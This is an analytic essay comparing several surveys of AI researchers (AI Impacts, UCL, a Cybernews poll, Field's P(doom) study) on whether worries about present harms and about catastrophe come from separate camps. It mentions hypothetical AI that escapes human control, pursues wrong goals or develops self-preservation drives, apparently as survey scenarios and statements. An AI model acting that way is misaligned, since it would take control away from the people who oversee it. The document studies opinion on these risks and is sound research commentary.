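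Women were also more likely than men to agree that carbon is a major concern (78% against 51%) and that releasing easily misused systems is unethical (74% against 53%), so they agreed more often with statements from both sides of the supposed divide. But gender differences of this size add only about 0.03 to the correlation between worry about carbon and worry about catastrophe, so we can infer little from them about whether the same people had both worries.

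Among the scientists Bao surveyed, by contrast, men and other respondents rated the risks about equally. That could be because Bao asked what was likely, while the NLP statements on carbon and misuse are about what should concern researchers.

### What respondents may have understood by "catastrophe"

The statement about nuclear war specifies how bad the outcome would be but is vague about how it would happen. A respondent who agreed might have been thinking of an AI system that escapes human control, a faulty military system that starts a war, or automated decisions that gradually wreck a society's institutions, and Michael and colleagues did not ask which.

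They suggest that women and minorities may be more pessimistic about dangerous future technology because present systems already harm them disproportionately, and that minorities may expect more powerful AI to hurt them first or worst. On either explanation, worry about present harms leads to worry about catastrophe, so the two-camp claim would be wrong about these researchers. But both explanations are guesses, and the survey has no question that could test them. If they are right, some of the 36% may have been thinking of discrimination on an enormous scale rather than losing control of a superhuman machine.

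The statement drew many complaints. Some respondents thought "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder, so Michael and colleagues believe that 36% understates the share seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That is probably true of serious harm in general. But 36% could overstate the share seriously concerned about catastrophe, since someone who puts the chance at 2% may still call it "plausible". Other respondents objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all, because people choose the data, the design and where to use a system. Anyone who disagreed for that reason may still have thought such a catastrophe plausible.

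Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement, and some guesses were far off. On average, they expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but 17% did. They expected 59% to agree that ethics can conflict with scientific progress, and 74% did. Their guesses about how colleagues were split on AGI were about right. Michael and colleagues suspect that loud voices on social media distort researchers' sense of what their colleagues believe. Claims that the ethics and safety communities despise each other, like the one Scott Aaronson made later that year, also rest on an impression of what other researchers think, though the survey didn't ask respondents to guess about that.

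## The AI Impacts surveys of machine learning authors

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks about catastrophe in several ways and also asks about present harms. Bao did not ask scientists about catastrophe, and Michael and colleagues covered it in a single statement. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which announces the latest round of AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI, lists three earlier rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The first two rounds sampled people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023 Grace's team added three more conferences and a journal. They ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026.

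Most of the questionnaire is about when AI will reach various milestones, but two parts are about harm. In one, respondents rate whether each of eleven scenarios deserves no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. In the other, they estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Most of the scenarios are ethics concerns and the second part is about a safety concern, so the survey collects views on both from the same researchers.

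### Eleven scenarios

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In October 2023, 1,345 of the respondents rated the scenarios. The table gives the share who thought each scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern, alongside December 2024 figures from Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site.

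| Scenario, shortened | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
| AI manipulates large-scale public opinion | 79% | 77% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
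| Powerful AI has the wrong goals (two scenarios) | At least a third for each | 46% and 43% |

In a preprint of the same article, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that more than half of respondents thought six of the scenarios warranted substantial or extreme concern. These include the first five in the table. The sixth is probably AI bias that makes unjust situations worse, which came next when Grace and colleagues ordered the scenarios by the share of "extreme" answers. The other three are people spending less time with one another, near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless, and near-full automation leaving most people without a sense of meaning.

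Only the two scenarios about wrong goals are clearly safety concerns. In one, a powerful AI system whose goals are not set right causes a catastrophe. In the other, AI with the wrong goals gains great power and leaves people with less say in what happens. Engineered viruses could kill many people, but people still control the AI in that scenario, so it falls between the two groups.

The machine learning authors worried more about false information than about AI with the wrong goals, as the public did in most of the polls. But about a third of them rated even the least worrying of the eleven scenarios a substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can be concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that the ratings don't show which reason applies. Deepfakes had already spread widely by 2023, which probably helps explain why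 they ranked first.

### Probabilities of extinction

Almost every respondent in 2023 answered two questions about extinction. For one, they were asked to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the other question, chosen at random.

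| Question | Respondents | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is extremely bad | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

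Respondents asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave a higher average probability (19.4%) than those asked about AI causing extinction in any way (16.2%), and the gap is too large to be explained by chance. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Naming a mechanism probably made extinction easier to imagine.

The first question also produced much lower numbers, even though it told people to assume that very powerful machines will exist, which should, if anything, raise the probability. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered their answers. Some may also have counted disempowerment as only "on balance bad". The same researchers gave 9% or about 17% on average depending on how the question was asked, so their views on extinction are rough at best.

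In 2019, between the first two AI Impacts surveys, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers a similar question about high-level machine intelligence. They contacted 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. According to Grace and colleagues, the median answers were 20% for an extremely good effect, 27% for a good one, 16% for a neutral one, 10% for a bad one and 2% for an extremely bad one. The AI Impacts median for an extremely bad effect was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The lower 2019 figure looks more like a difference between the two survey teams than a change in researchers' views, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

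Many optimists took extinction seriously. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good long-run effects more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad effects, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. Since 58% of all respondents gave such effects at least a 5% chance, the share among the non-optimists must be about 78%. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.28 between optimism and giving such effects at least a 5% chance, partly because each respondent's probabilities have to add up to 100%. Respondents could also take extinction seriously and still reject other people's warnings. Of the 671 who answered a question about people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% thought those concerns were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

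### The round of December 2024

According to Portfolio, Grace's team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580, after removing people they had invited by mistake. The response rate was 10%, down from 15%. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 round was much larger. Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

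The median probability that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 1,489 people answered. Their mean answer was 18.2%, and 51% of them gave 10% or more. Two other accounts agree. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, gives the same number of answers and a median of 10%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes a December 2024 survey, evidently this one, in which a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more.

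Opinion changed much less than the doubling of the median suggests. In 2023, about 46.5% of those who answered any of the three versions gave 10% or more, and in 2024, 51% did. Few people give numbers between 5% and 10%, so the median, which is the middle respondent's answer, jumps from one to the other when the share giving 10% or more passes one half. The rise of four or five points is larger than chance alone would usually produce, but a fall in the response rate could also explain some of it, if worried researchers were more willing to reply.

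Ratings of the most worrying scenarios fell by two or three points over the same period. The extinction figures rose while the misinformation rating fell, which is the direction the distraction claim predicts. But if about half of the respondents rated the scenarios, as in 2023, chance alone could move the ratings by about three points. Comparing the two rounds also doesn't test the claim, because both came after the extinction statement of May 2023.

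The 2022 and 2023 rounds came before and after that statement and would be a better comparison, but Grace's team added the list of scenarios only in 2023. Answers about extinction barely changed between those rounds. The mean went from 15.7% to 16.2% on the general question and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the loss-of-control question, while the medians stayed the same. On the question about long-run effects, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. If the warnings distracted machine learning authors from present harms, they did so without making extinction seem more likely.

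The 2024 answers also show that a researcher can count as worried about AI safety by the probability they give but not by their rating of concern. While 51% gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 10% or more, only 46% and 43% thought that the two wrong-goals scenarios deserved substantial concern. At least 8% of the sample must therefore have given a chance of 10% or more without thinking that the lower-rated scenario deserved substantial concern. These researchers may expect the danger to come after the thirty years that the ratings cover, or from people misusing AI, or they may find it hard to feel concern about something so abstract.

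### Did the same researchers worry about both?

The overall results set a minimum for the overlap between ethics and safety concerns. In 2023, 86% of respondents were concerned about false information, and 47% of those asked the general question about extinction gave it a probability of at least 10%. Grace's team assigned the questions at random, so both figures should hold for the whole sample. If they do, at least 33% of respondents held both views. That is at least seven in ten of those who put extinction at 10% or more, so few researchers could have been worried about extinction but not about false information.

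The opposite group, researchers who worry about false information but consider extinction very unlikely, could be larger. In the 2024 round, at least a quarter of researchers gave extinction a probability of 1% or less, and 83% were concerned about false information, so at least 8% must have held both views. The true share could be several times larger. The correlation between the two 2023 answers could be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.38, and narrowing that range would require individual answers.

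Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, that the questionnaire randomly assigns each respondent one of several questions at each stage to keep the survey short. Most questions therefore reach between 5% and 50% of the sample. About half of the 2023 respondents rated the scenarios, while 97% answered the question about long-run effects and 95% answered one of the three versions of the extinction question. About 1,280 people should therefore have both rated the scenarios and answered an extinction question, of whom about 640 saw the general version and about 320 saw each of the others.

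That sample is large enough that if the true correlation were zero, the measured one would usually fall between −0.06 and 0.06. Since the three versions produced different averages, an analyst should compare people who saw the same version. The analyst should also compare ranks rather than raw percentages, because a few answers near 100% could otherwise dominate the result.

Grace and colleagues present the ratings and the probabilities one after the other but give no correlation between them in their results. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who worked on the survey, posted a reanalysis of the 2023 round on the AI Impacts blog in December 2024 and described the new material as charts and open-source code. Tom Adamczewski looked at how to analyse forecasts of when milestones will arrive in a report published the same month by AI Impacts (2024). Nobody seems to have published the correlation between the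 two kinds of worry, though anyone could compute it from the full set of anonymised responses, which is linked from a copy of the results page on the forum LessWrong, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

Response style should affect a correlation between a probability and a rating in this survey less than it affects correlations within the Clearer Thinking list, where every answer used the same scale, because typing in a percentage is a different task from ticking a box. An analyst could also correlate the survey's ratings of misinformation, inequality and bias with its ratings of the two wrong-goals scenarios. If worry about wrong goals correlated with worry about bias almost as strongly as worry about inequality does, machine learning authors would have a general level of worry much like the one Travis M. found among the public.

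The random assignment also allows a small test of whether thinking about present harms reduces worry about extinction, the reverse of the effect Hoes and Gilardi looked for. According to Grace, half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks before the questionnaire first mentioned extinction. If those questions made extinction seem less pressing, this half should have given it lower probabilities than the other half. With about 1,300 people in each half, the test would usually detect a difference of two points. The test wouldn't be clean, because the list of scenarios includes two about AI with the wrong goals, and the other half answered different questions at that stage.

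Grace and colleagues published the result of one experiment that bears on the divide. They asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, defined as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. Everyone read four examples, including research on long-term existential risks, and a random half also read a fifth, about identifying and reducing biases in AI models. If many researchers supported work on bias but resented work on extinction, or the reverse, the fifth example could have changed their answers. It made no detectable difference among 1,329 respondents (p = 0.56). Overall, 70% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

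This suggests that most machine learning authors don't see safety research as a rival to work on bias. It doesn't show that there are no camps, because gains among people who care about bias could have cancelled losses among people who don't. The original definition was also already broad enough for most ethics researchers. Its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret and policy research on how the public can benefit from AI.

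### Who replies, and who runs the survey

Critics have argued that a survey with a 15% response rate mostly reaches people who already worry about AI. Grace replies that this rate is typical or high. She cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Her response rate is therefore not unusually low, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample.

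Her other replies are stronger. Her team wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, offered payment, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known they would be asked about extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. If researchers who consider extinction far-fetched were avoiding the subject, more of them should have quit when it came up.

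Grace also looked at respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so committed safety researchers can't be responsible for that number. Only 10.3% said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, which puts a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers in the sample. This is convincing evidence that enthusiasts didn't skew the result, but it is less convincing about sceptics, because a researcher who finds the subject silly may have thought little about it and also ignored the survey invitation. Grace acknowledges that some people refuse for such reasons and mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting they could be about 10% of those who don't reply.

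Some groups responded less than others, but this seems either to have had little effect on the results or to have made them understate worry. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about one in ten of those invited. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so a more balanced sample would have been slightly more worried.

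Grace compares her methods favourably with those of a larger University College London survey, which had a 4% response rate and apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. The comparison looks less favourable after the 2024 round, in which her own team set aside 23% of responses, though this was because the invitations had gone to the wrong people.

For judging whether there are two camps, the vague invitation matters more than the response rate. When people take part because they worry about at least one kind of harm, unrelated worries look opposed among the respondents, as in the example of the 84 worriers in the first section. Because the invitation was vague, few machine learning authors could have joined this survey for that reason, so the correlation should be less distorted than in a survey of activists or of people who follow AI debates online.

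Another objection is about who funds and designs the survey. AI Impacts designs and runs the survey itself, and Grace accepts that the organization's affiliations link it to the AI safety community. She replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias on purpose.

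That is a good answer to the charge of cheating, but a more plausible worry is that people who think extinction is the most important question will ask about it more than about anything else. In the 2023 round, nearly everyone answered two questions about extinction, while only half rated misinformation or bias, once each. The questionnaire therefore measures safety concerns much more fully than ethics concerns. But respondents who were asked about both could still give high or low answers on each, so the imbalance does not create a correlation between the two.

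### Vague scenarios and urgent harms

Tim van Erven, who works on machine learning at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later wished he hadn't. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he criticises it for "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism", and says the scenarios are unclear about what the AI could do and when.

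He is right that most versions of the question name no mechanism. A respondent who writes 5% could be thinking of engineered viruses, an AI that escapes control or a slow loss of human power over institutions. But one version names loss of human control, and it drew the highest probabilities. If vagueness were inflating the numbers, answers to this more specific version should have been lower. Specifying the AI's abilities and the date might still have lowered them.

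Grace's general reply is that her team tests questions by having people think aloud while they answer, and then asks about the same subject in several ways. The medians stay at 5% or 10% across these versions, but they might not across bigger changes in format. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of rare events. Grace and colleagues hope that AI researchers' training in numbers makes them less prone to this. If it doesn't, respondents who answer 5% may mean little more than "unlikely, but not impossible".

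This is a serious problem for estimating how likely extinction is, but a smaller one for finding out whether the same people worry about extinction and bias. If everyone's probabilities were ten times too high, the order of the respondents would stay the same, and so would a correlation based on ranks.

Van Erven also calls the survey a distraction, saying that people use such "vague, hyped-up notions" to draw attention away from mundane but much more urgent problems. Grace answers in Scientific American that it is important for at least one survey to find out whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, though not necessarily "to the exclusion of all else". She also notes in the FAQ that half of the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rulers before they read anything about extinction.

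Van Erven and Grace can both be right, because van Erven is talking about the survey's effect on public debate and Grace about its contents. The abstract by Grace and colleagues mentions respondents' concern about misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality right after the extinction figures. But according to Portfolio, people quote the survey's extinction number most often. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that reading this number doesn't make individuals care less about deepfakes, but they did not test what editors choose to print.

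Portfolio compares the extinction figures with the University College London survey, in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry, and treats the two results as compatible.

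## The UCL survey that asked researchers for their one greatest worry

The 3% comes from a survey that O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. The survey fell between the AI Impacts rounds of October 2023 and December 2024, so timing can't explain why about half of the AI Impacts respondents gave extinction at least a 10% chance while hardly any of the UCL respondents wrote about it.

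### Who answered

O'Donovan and colleagues found their researchers through arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers, often before peer review. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language), then emailed a random 99,516 of the 165,226 authors. This group is wider than the one AI Impacts contacts, which is made up of authors at six leading venues, because it includes scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

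The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Of these, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were included in the analysis. Those 4,260 were 4.3% of the people invited, which explains the 4% that Grace cites when she compares the survey with her own. According to the paper, the analysis included only people who clicked "yes" on a consent form, which probably accounts for most of the completed questionnaires that Grace says the team excluded.

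She is still right that the team made no visible effort to measure who didn't reply. Unlike AI Impacts, the team didn't pay respondents, so researchers without strong views had less reason to answer. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical. In the final sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 81% were men. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China.

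### From 3,718 answers to 51 topics

Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer. The team first tried topic-modelling software, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51, including one for answers that made no sense as worries. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

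| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environment | 1.3% |

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and that few of the people who wrote about misuse said what kind they had in mind. The top two topics, malicious use and misuse, are hard to tell apart. Malicious use means deliberate harm and misuse means incorrect or inappropriate use, but the paper's example of misuse is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. The paper does not report how often two people sorting the same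 answers agreed.

The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided each subject. Karanam points out that existential risk did not make the top ten. But the team counted alignment and control separately, and if no answer fell under both, together they would come to 7.4% and rank fourth, just above jobs. Adding the answers on advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) gives at most 12.0%, more than any single topic. Combining the ethics topics in the same way (misinformation, jobs, bias, privacy, concentrated power and inequality) gives as much as 32.1%. So ethics concerns lead safety concerns by roughly two or three to one under any reasonable grouping, a much smaller gap than it would look from the 3% figure alone.

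### Do researchers see AI as a normal technology?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. O'Donovan's team means that researchers worry about how people will deploy AI and what harm that will do, rather than about a potential superintelligence. Their best evidence is that nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. They call the 3% a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

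A researcher who named misinformation as their greatest worry may also think extinction is a serious possibility, so we can't conclude from the 3% who named existential risk that researchers hardly care about it. Bias is one of the central concerns of AI ethics, and 4.5% named it, about 40 more people than named existential risk. Nobody concludes from this that researchers hardly care about bias, because a researcher can name misinformation and still think bias is a serious problem.

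Asking for one greatest worry leaves out concerns that the same researchers reported elsewhere in the survey. Another question let them tick as many possible harms as they liked from a list. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% more cybercrime. When they wrote in their one greatest worry, 8.8% named misinformation and 4.0% named privacy. About nine times as many researchers ticked misinformation as named it their greatest worry, and for privacy the ratio was about sixteen. The ratios differ too much between topics to give an estimate of how many researchers take existential risk seriously, but the share must be far more than the 3.4% who named it, unless the ratio for existential risk is much lower than the others.

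In the same survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The question left AGI undefined, and someone can believe that AGI is coming and still expect it to behave like any other tool. But describing researchers as seeing AI as a "normal technology" is still odd when half of them expect it to match human intellect.

The "malicious use" category also covers more than ordinary harms. It would have included UCL respondents worried about spam as well as those worried about dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses. In the AI Impacts survey, 73% were concerned about the latter.

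The UCL survey paper's claim that researchers put near-term harms first is better supported. AI Impacts reports something similar in passing. Grace writes that, anecdotally, AI researchers commonly express more concern about problems other than extinction. She adds that some of her respondents who gave probabilities for extinction or disempowerment mentioned other risks in their comments.

### What a single answer can say about two camps

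The formula for single choices, given in the first section, shows how little the UCL answers can reveal about overlap. With 4.5% naming bias and 3.4% naming existential risk, it gives

r = −√( (0.045 × 0.034) / (0.955 × 0.966) ) ≈ −0.04

This would be the correlation if everyone named exactly one worry, whatever they believed about the rest. But the shares in the full list add up to about 137%, so answers fell under about 1.37 topics on average, and somewhere between 18% and 37% of them fell under more than one. Some answers may therefore have mentioned both bias and extinction, which would raise the correlation.

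A few answers that mention both worries would be enough to change the sign of the correlation. Of the 3,718 answers, about 167 mentioned bias and 126 mentioned existential risk. If the two were unrelated, about six answers should mention both. If none did, r would be −0.04, and if a dozen did, it would be about +0.04. Either way, r reflects how people answer when asked for only one worry.

The same data could provide a better test. If the strong version of the two-camp claim were true, the 126 people who named existential risk should have been much less likely than their colleagues to tick misinformation or cybercrime on the list. About 77% of all researchers ticked misinformation, and the figure for a group of 126 would be accurate to about seven points, so a difference that large would be easy to see. O'Donovan and colleagues looked for differences by gender, sector, optimism, views of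 the public and belief in AGI, but they don't report this comparison.

One published answer does come from someone who fits the two-camp description. This respondent feared what bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry companies would do with AI, and added, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". The question was open-ended, so the respondent volunteered this rejection. A count of such rejections would be useful.

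### The division over AGI and hype

The clearest differences in the survey are between researchers who think AGI is inevitable and those who don't. In the first group, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% in the second. These figures probably describe each topic separately, since the two together make up as much as 7.4% of all answers. But only 2% of the first group named hype, compared with 10% of the second.

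Hype is therefore about as common a worry among AGI sceptics as malicious use is in the whole sample, and the sceptics named it about ten times as often as existential risk. The topic covers exaggerated claims of every kind. The paper's example is a respondent who complains that people overhype AI "or else see it as an evil in and of itself". Some sceptics who named hype were presumably thinking of sales talk, and others of predictions of doom.

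Of the researchers who think AGI is inevitable, 5% named privacy as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of those who don't. This runs against the two-camp claim, which predicts that an ethics concern like privacy would be more common among people who dismiss AGI. Part of the gap could be a side effect of asking for only one worry, since sceptics who named hype could not also name privacy, but that effect is small. If the extra eight percentage points for hype among sceptics came proportionally from every other topic, privacy would fall only from 5% to about 4.6%. So belief in AGI goes with more worry about at least one present harm as well as about catastrophe. The paper mentions no such gap for bias.

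This fits what Michael and colleagues found among language researchers two years earlier, when the biggest disagreement was over how good large models are and whether to keep enlarging them. It also fits the underlying disagreement Bristow and colleagues described, over whether anyone will be able to build agents that nobody can control. Researchers seem to divide over what AI will be able to do. Someone who thinks AGI is a sales pitch has no reason to fear it, but may care about lost jobs or invaded privacy as much as someone who fears it.

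According to O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers who expect AGI are also much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew reports that they tend to see more benefits than risks. In the whole sample, 29% wanted development to go as fast as possible and about 40% did not. So worry about extinction is most common in the group that is also keener on speed. Different people within the group could hold these two views, but AI Impacts found many individual optimists who gave extinction a real chance, so some people probably hold both.

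Women named bias twice as often as men (8% against 4%). With about 670 women and 3,000 men answering, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of those who named bias were men, because men made up most of the sample. The paper doesn't report whether women and men differed on existential risk, so the survey neither confirms nor contradicts the NLP survey's finding that women were more likely to think an AI catastrophe plausible.

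Researchers in companies named hype more often than others did (7% against 4%), which is some evidence against the view that companies mainly produce hype and academics mainly complain about it. They also named jobs slightly more often, and almost none named the environment. Karanam found that about the same share of researchers in universities and industry named existential risk. She takes this as a sign that the language of existential risk, once niche, has spread beyond Silicon Valley, although her article's headline says researchers seem not to be concerned.

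### Why the UCL and AI Impacts results can both be true

The two surveys agree fairly well where their question formats were similar. Misinformation came first in both, with 77% of UCL respondents ticking it and more than 80% of AI Impacts respondents rating it a serious concern. Loss of control ranked well below it in both, though at least a third of AI Impacts respondents were seriously concerned about AI with the wrong goals.

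Worry about AI ethics and worry about AI safety diverge only where UCL allowed researchers a single answer. If 40% of researchers took the danger of AI with the wrong goals seriously, each of them took seven other harms equally seriously, and each named one of the eight at random, 5% would name it. UCL's results for alignment and for existential risk are in that range. Seven other harms is a reasonable assumption, since more than half of AI Impacts respondents were seriously concerned about each of six of the eleven scenarios.

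The open-ended question lowers the figures further, because people write what comes to mind first, which is often something they have seen recently. When people rate a list of risks, they think of extinction because the list names it. Both methods are valid, but the open-ended question measures which worries people think of unprompted, while the ratings measure which worries they hold when someone mentions them.

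Estimating a risk's probability is also different from naming a greatest worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance over the long run could name deepfakes as her greatest worry because they are already here and she can do something about them. She would be among the 51% in the December 2024 AI Impacts round but not among UCL's 3%, and her two answers would be consistent.

O'Donovan and colleagues see the AI Impacts survey as badly framed. They argue that asking experts for the probability of extinction reveals little about how diverse or uncertain their views are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. That seems unfair, because the survey also asked about present harms, and respondents' estimates of the probability of extinction varied widely. O'Donovan and colleagues also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. But the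 UCL team had its own expectations, including a hypothesis that people close to a technology are less certain about it than people further away. Its format also allows only one answer, which will always make a worry look unimportant if few people rank it first.

Each survey may also have put off a few people. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link where they could say why. Only twelve used it, and according to AI Impacts, two said they wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to. One consequence mentioned was that long-term risks would get attention at the expense of "systemic problems", which is the distraction claim. Twelve people are too few to show how common this reason is, but if many sceptics declined because of it, AI Impacts would be missing part of the ethics side.

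### A poll of 103 researchers in October 2026

The UCL fieldwork is more than two years old and, as Tech Brew noted, predates reasoning models. The cybersecurity news site Cybernews ran a newer poll of researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, just after the September warnings. Playtech in Romania (*Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*) and Alliancy in France (*L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*) reported the results.

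The survey asked researchers what they saw as the biggest risk of the next ten years. Misuse of AI by people came first, with 37.9%, followed by structural effects such as concentrated power, economic disruption and weaker institutions, with 28.2%. Misalignment, or AI with unintended goals, got 20.4%.

Fear of rogue AI may have grown, but comparing this 20.4% with UCL's 3.4% or 4.0% can't show it, because the surveys asked the question differently. Cybernews offered a few broad categories, while UCL used an empty box and 51 topics, and a worry tends to get more votes on a short list than in an open question. The short list also makes the split between concerns look deeper. By the single-choice formula, choosing structural effects and choosing misalignment correlate at −0.32, eight times the UCL figure for bias and existential risk, and this can happen without respondents being any more hostile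 to each other's concerns.

The misuse category doesn't help sort people into camps, because its examples range from disinformation, which is an ethics concern, to biological weapons, which could kill millions.

The poll is more useful for comparing the risks researchers named as biggest with the ratings the same researchers gave. Alliancy reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. Only 20.4% named misalignment as the biggest risk, so at least about a fifth of the sample gave catastrophe a chance of 10% or more but named a different risk. Some of them may expect the catastrophe to come from misuse. Nearly two-thirds thought it very or somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

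Views on the pace of development show the same pattern. According to Playtech, 39.2% wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed and another 15.7% wanted it suspended for a time. Together they make up 54.9%, so at least a third of the sample wanted development slowed or suspended while naming something other than misalignment as the main danger. Many of these supporters must have worried most about misuse or structural harm, although slowing down is usually seen as a demand of the safety side.

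The survey had 103 respondents, so each percentage could be off by eight to ten points. Misuse probably does rank above misalignment, but another sample could easily reverse the order of structural effects and misalignment. Participants had to have published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. About 44% were from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America, and neither account gives a response rate. The survey ran in a month when resignations and warnings about human extinction were in the news, so researchers who felt strongly about the subject were probably the most likely to reply. There is no way of knowing which side this favored more.

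## Safety researchers compared with other AI experts

Most AI researchers work on neither safety nor ethics, so a survey of the whole profession can miss a split between safety and ethics researchers. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* compared safety researchers with other AI experts. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

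### Nine statements about AGI

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, and about 100 were doctoral students. The safety researchers came mostly from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge. Field was a fellow there, and the fellowship funded the survey.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field told them that AGI meant AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

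| Statement, shortened | All, agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
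| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
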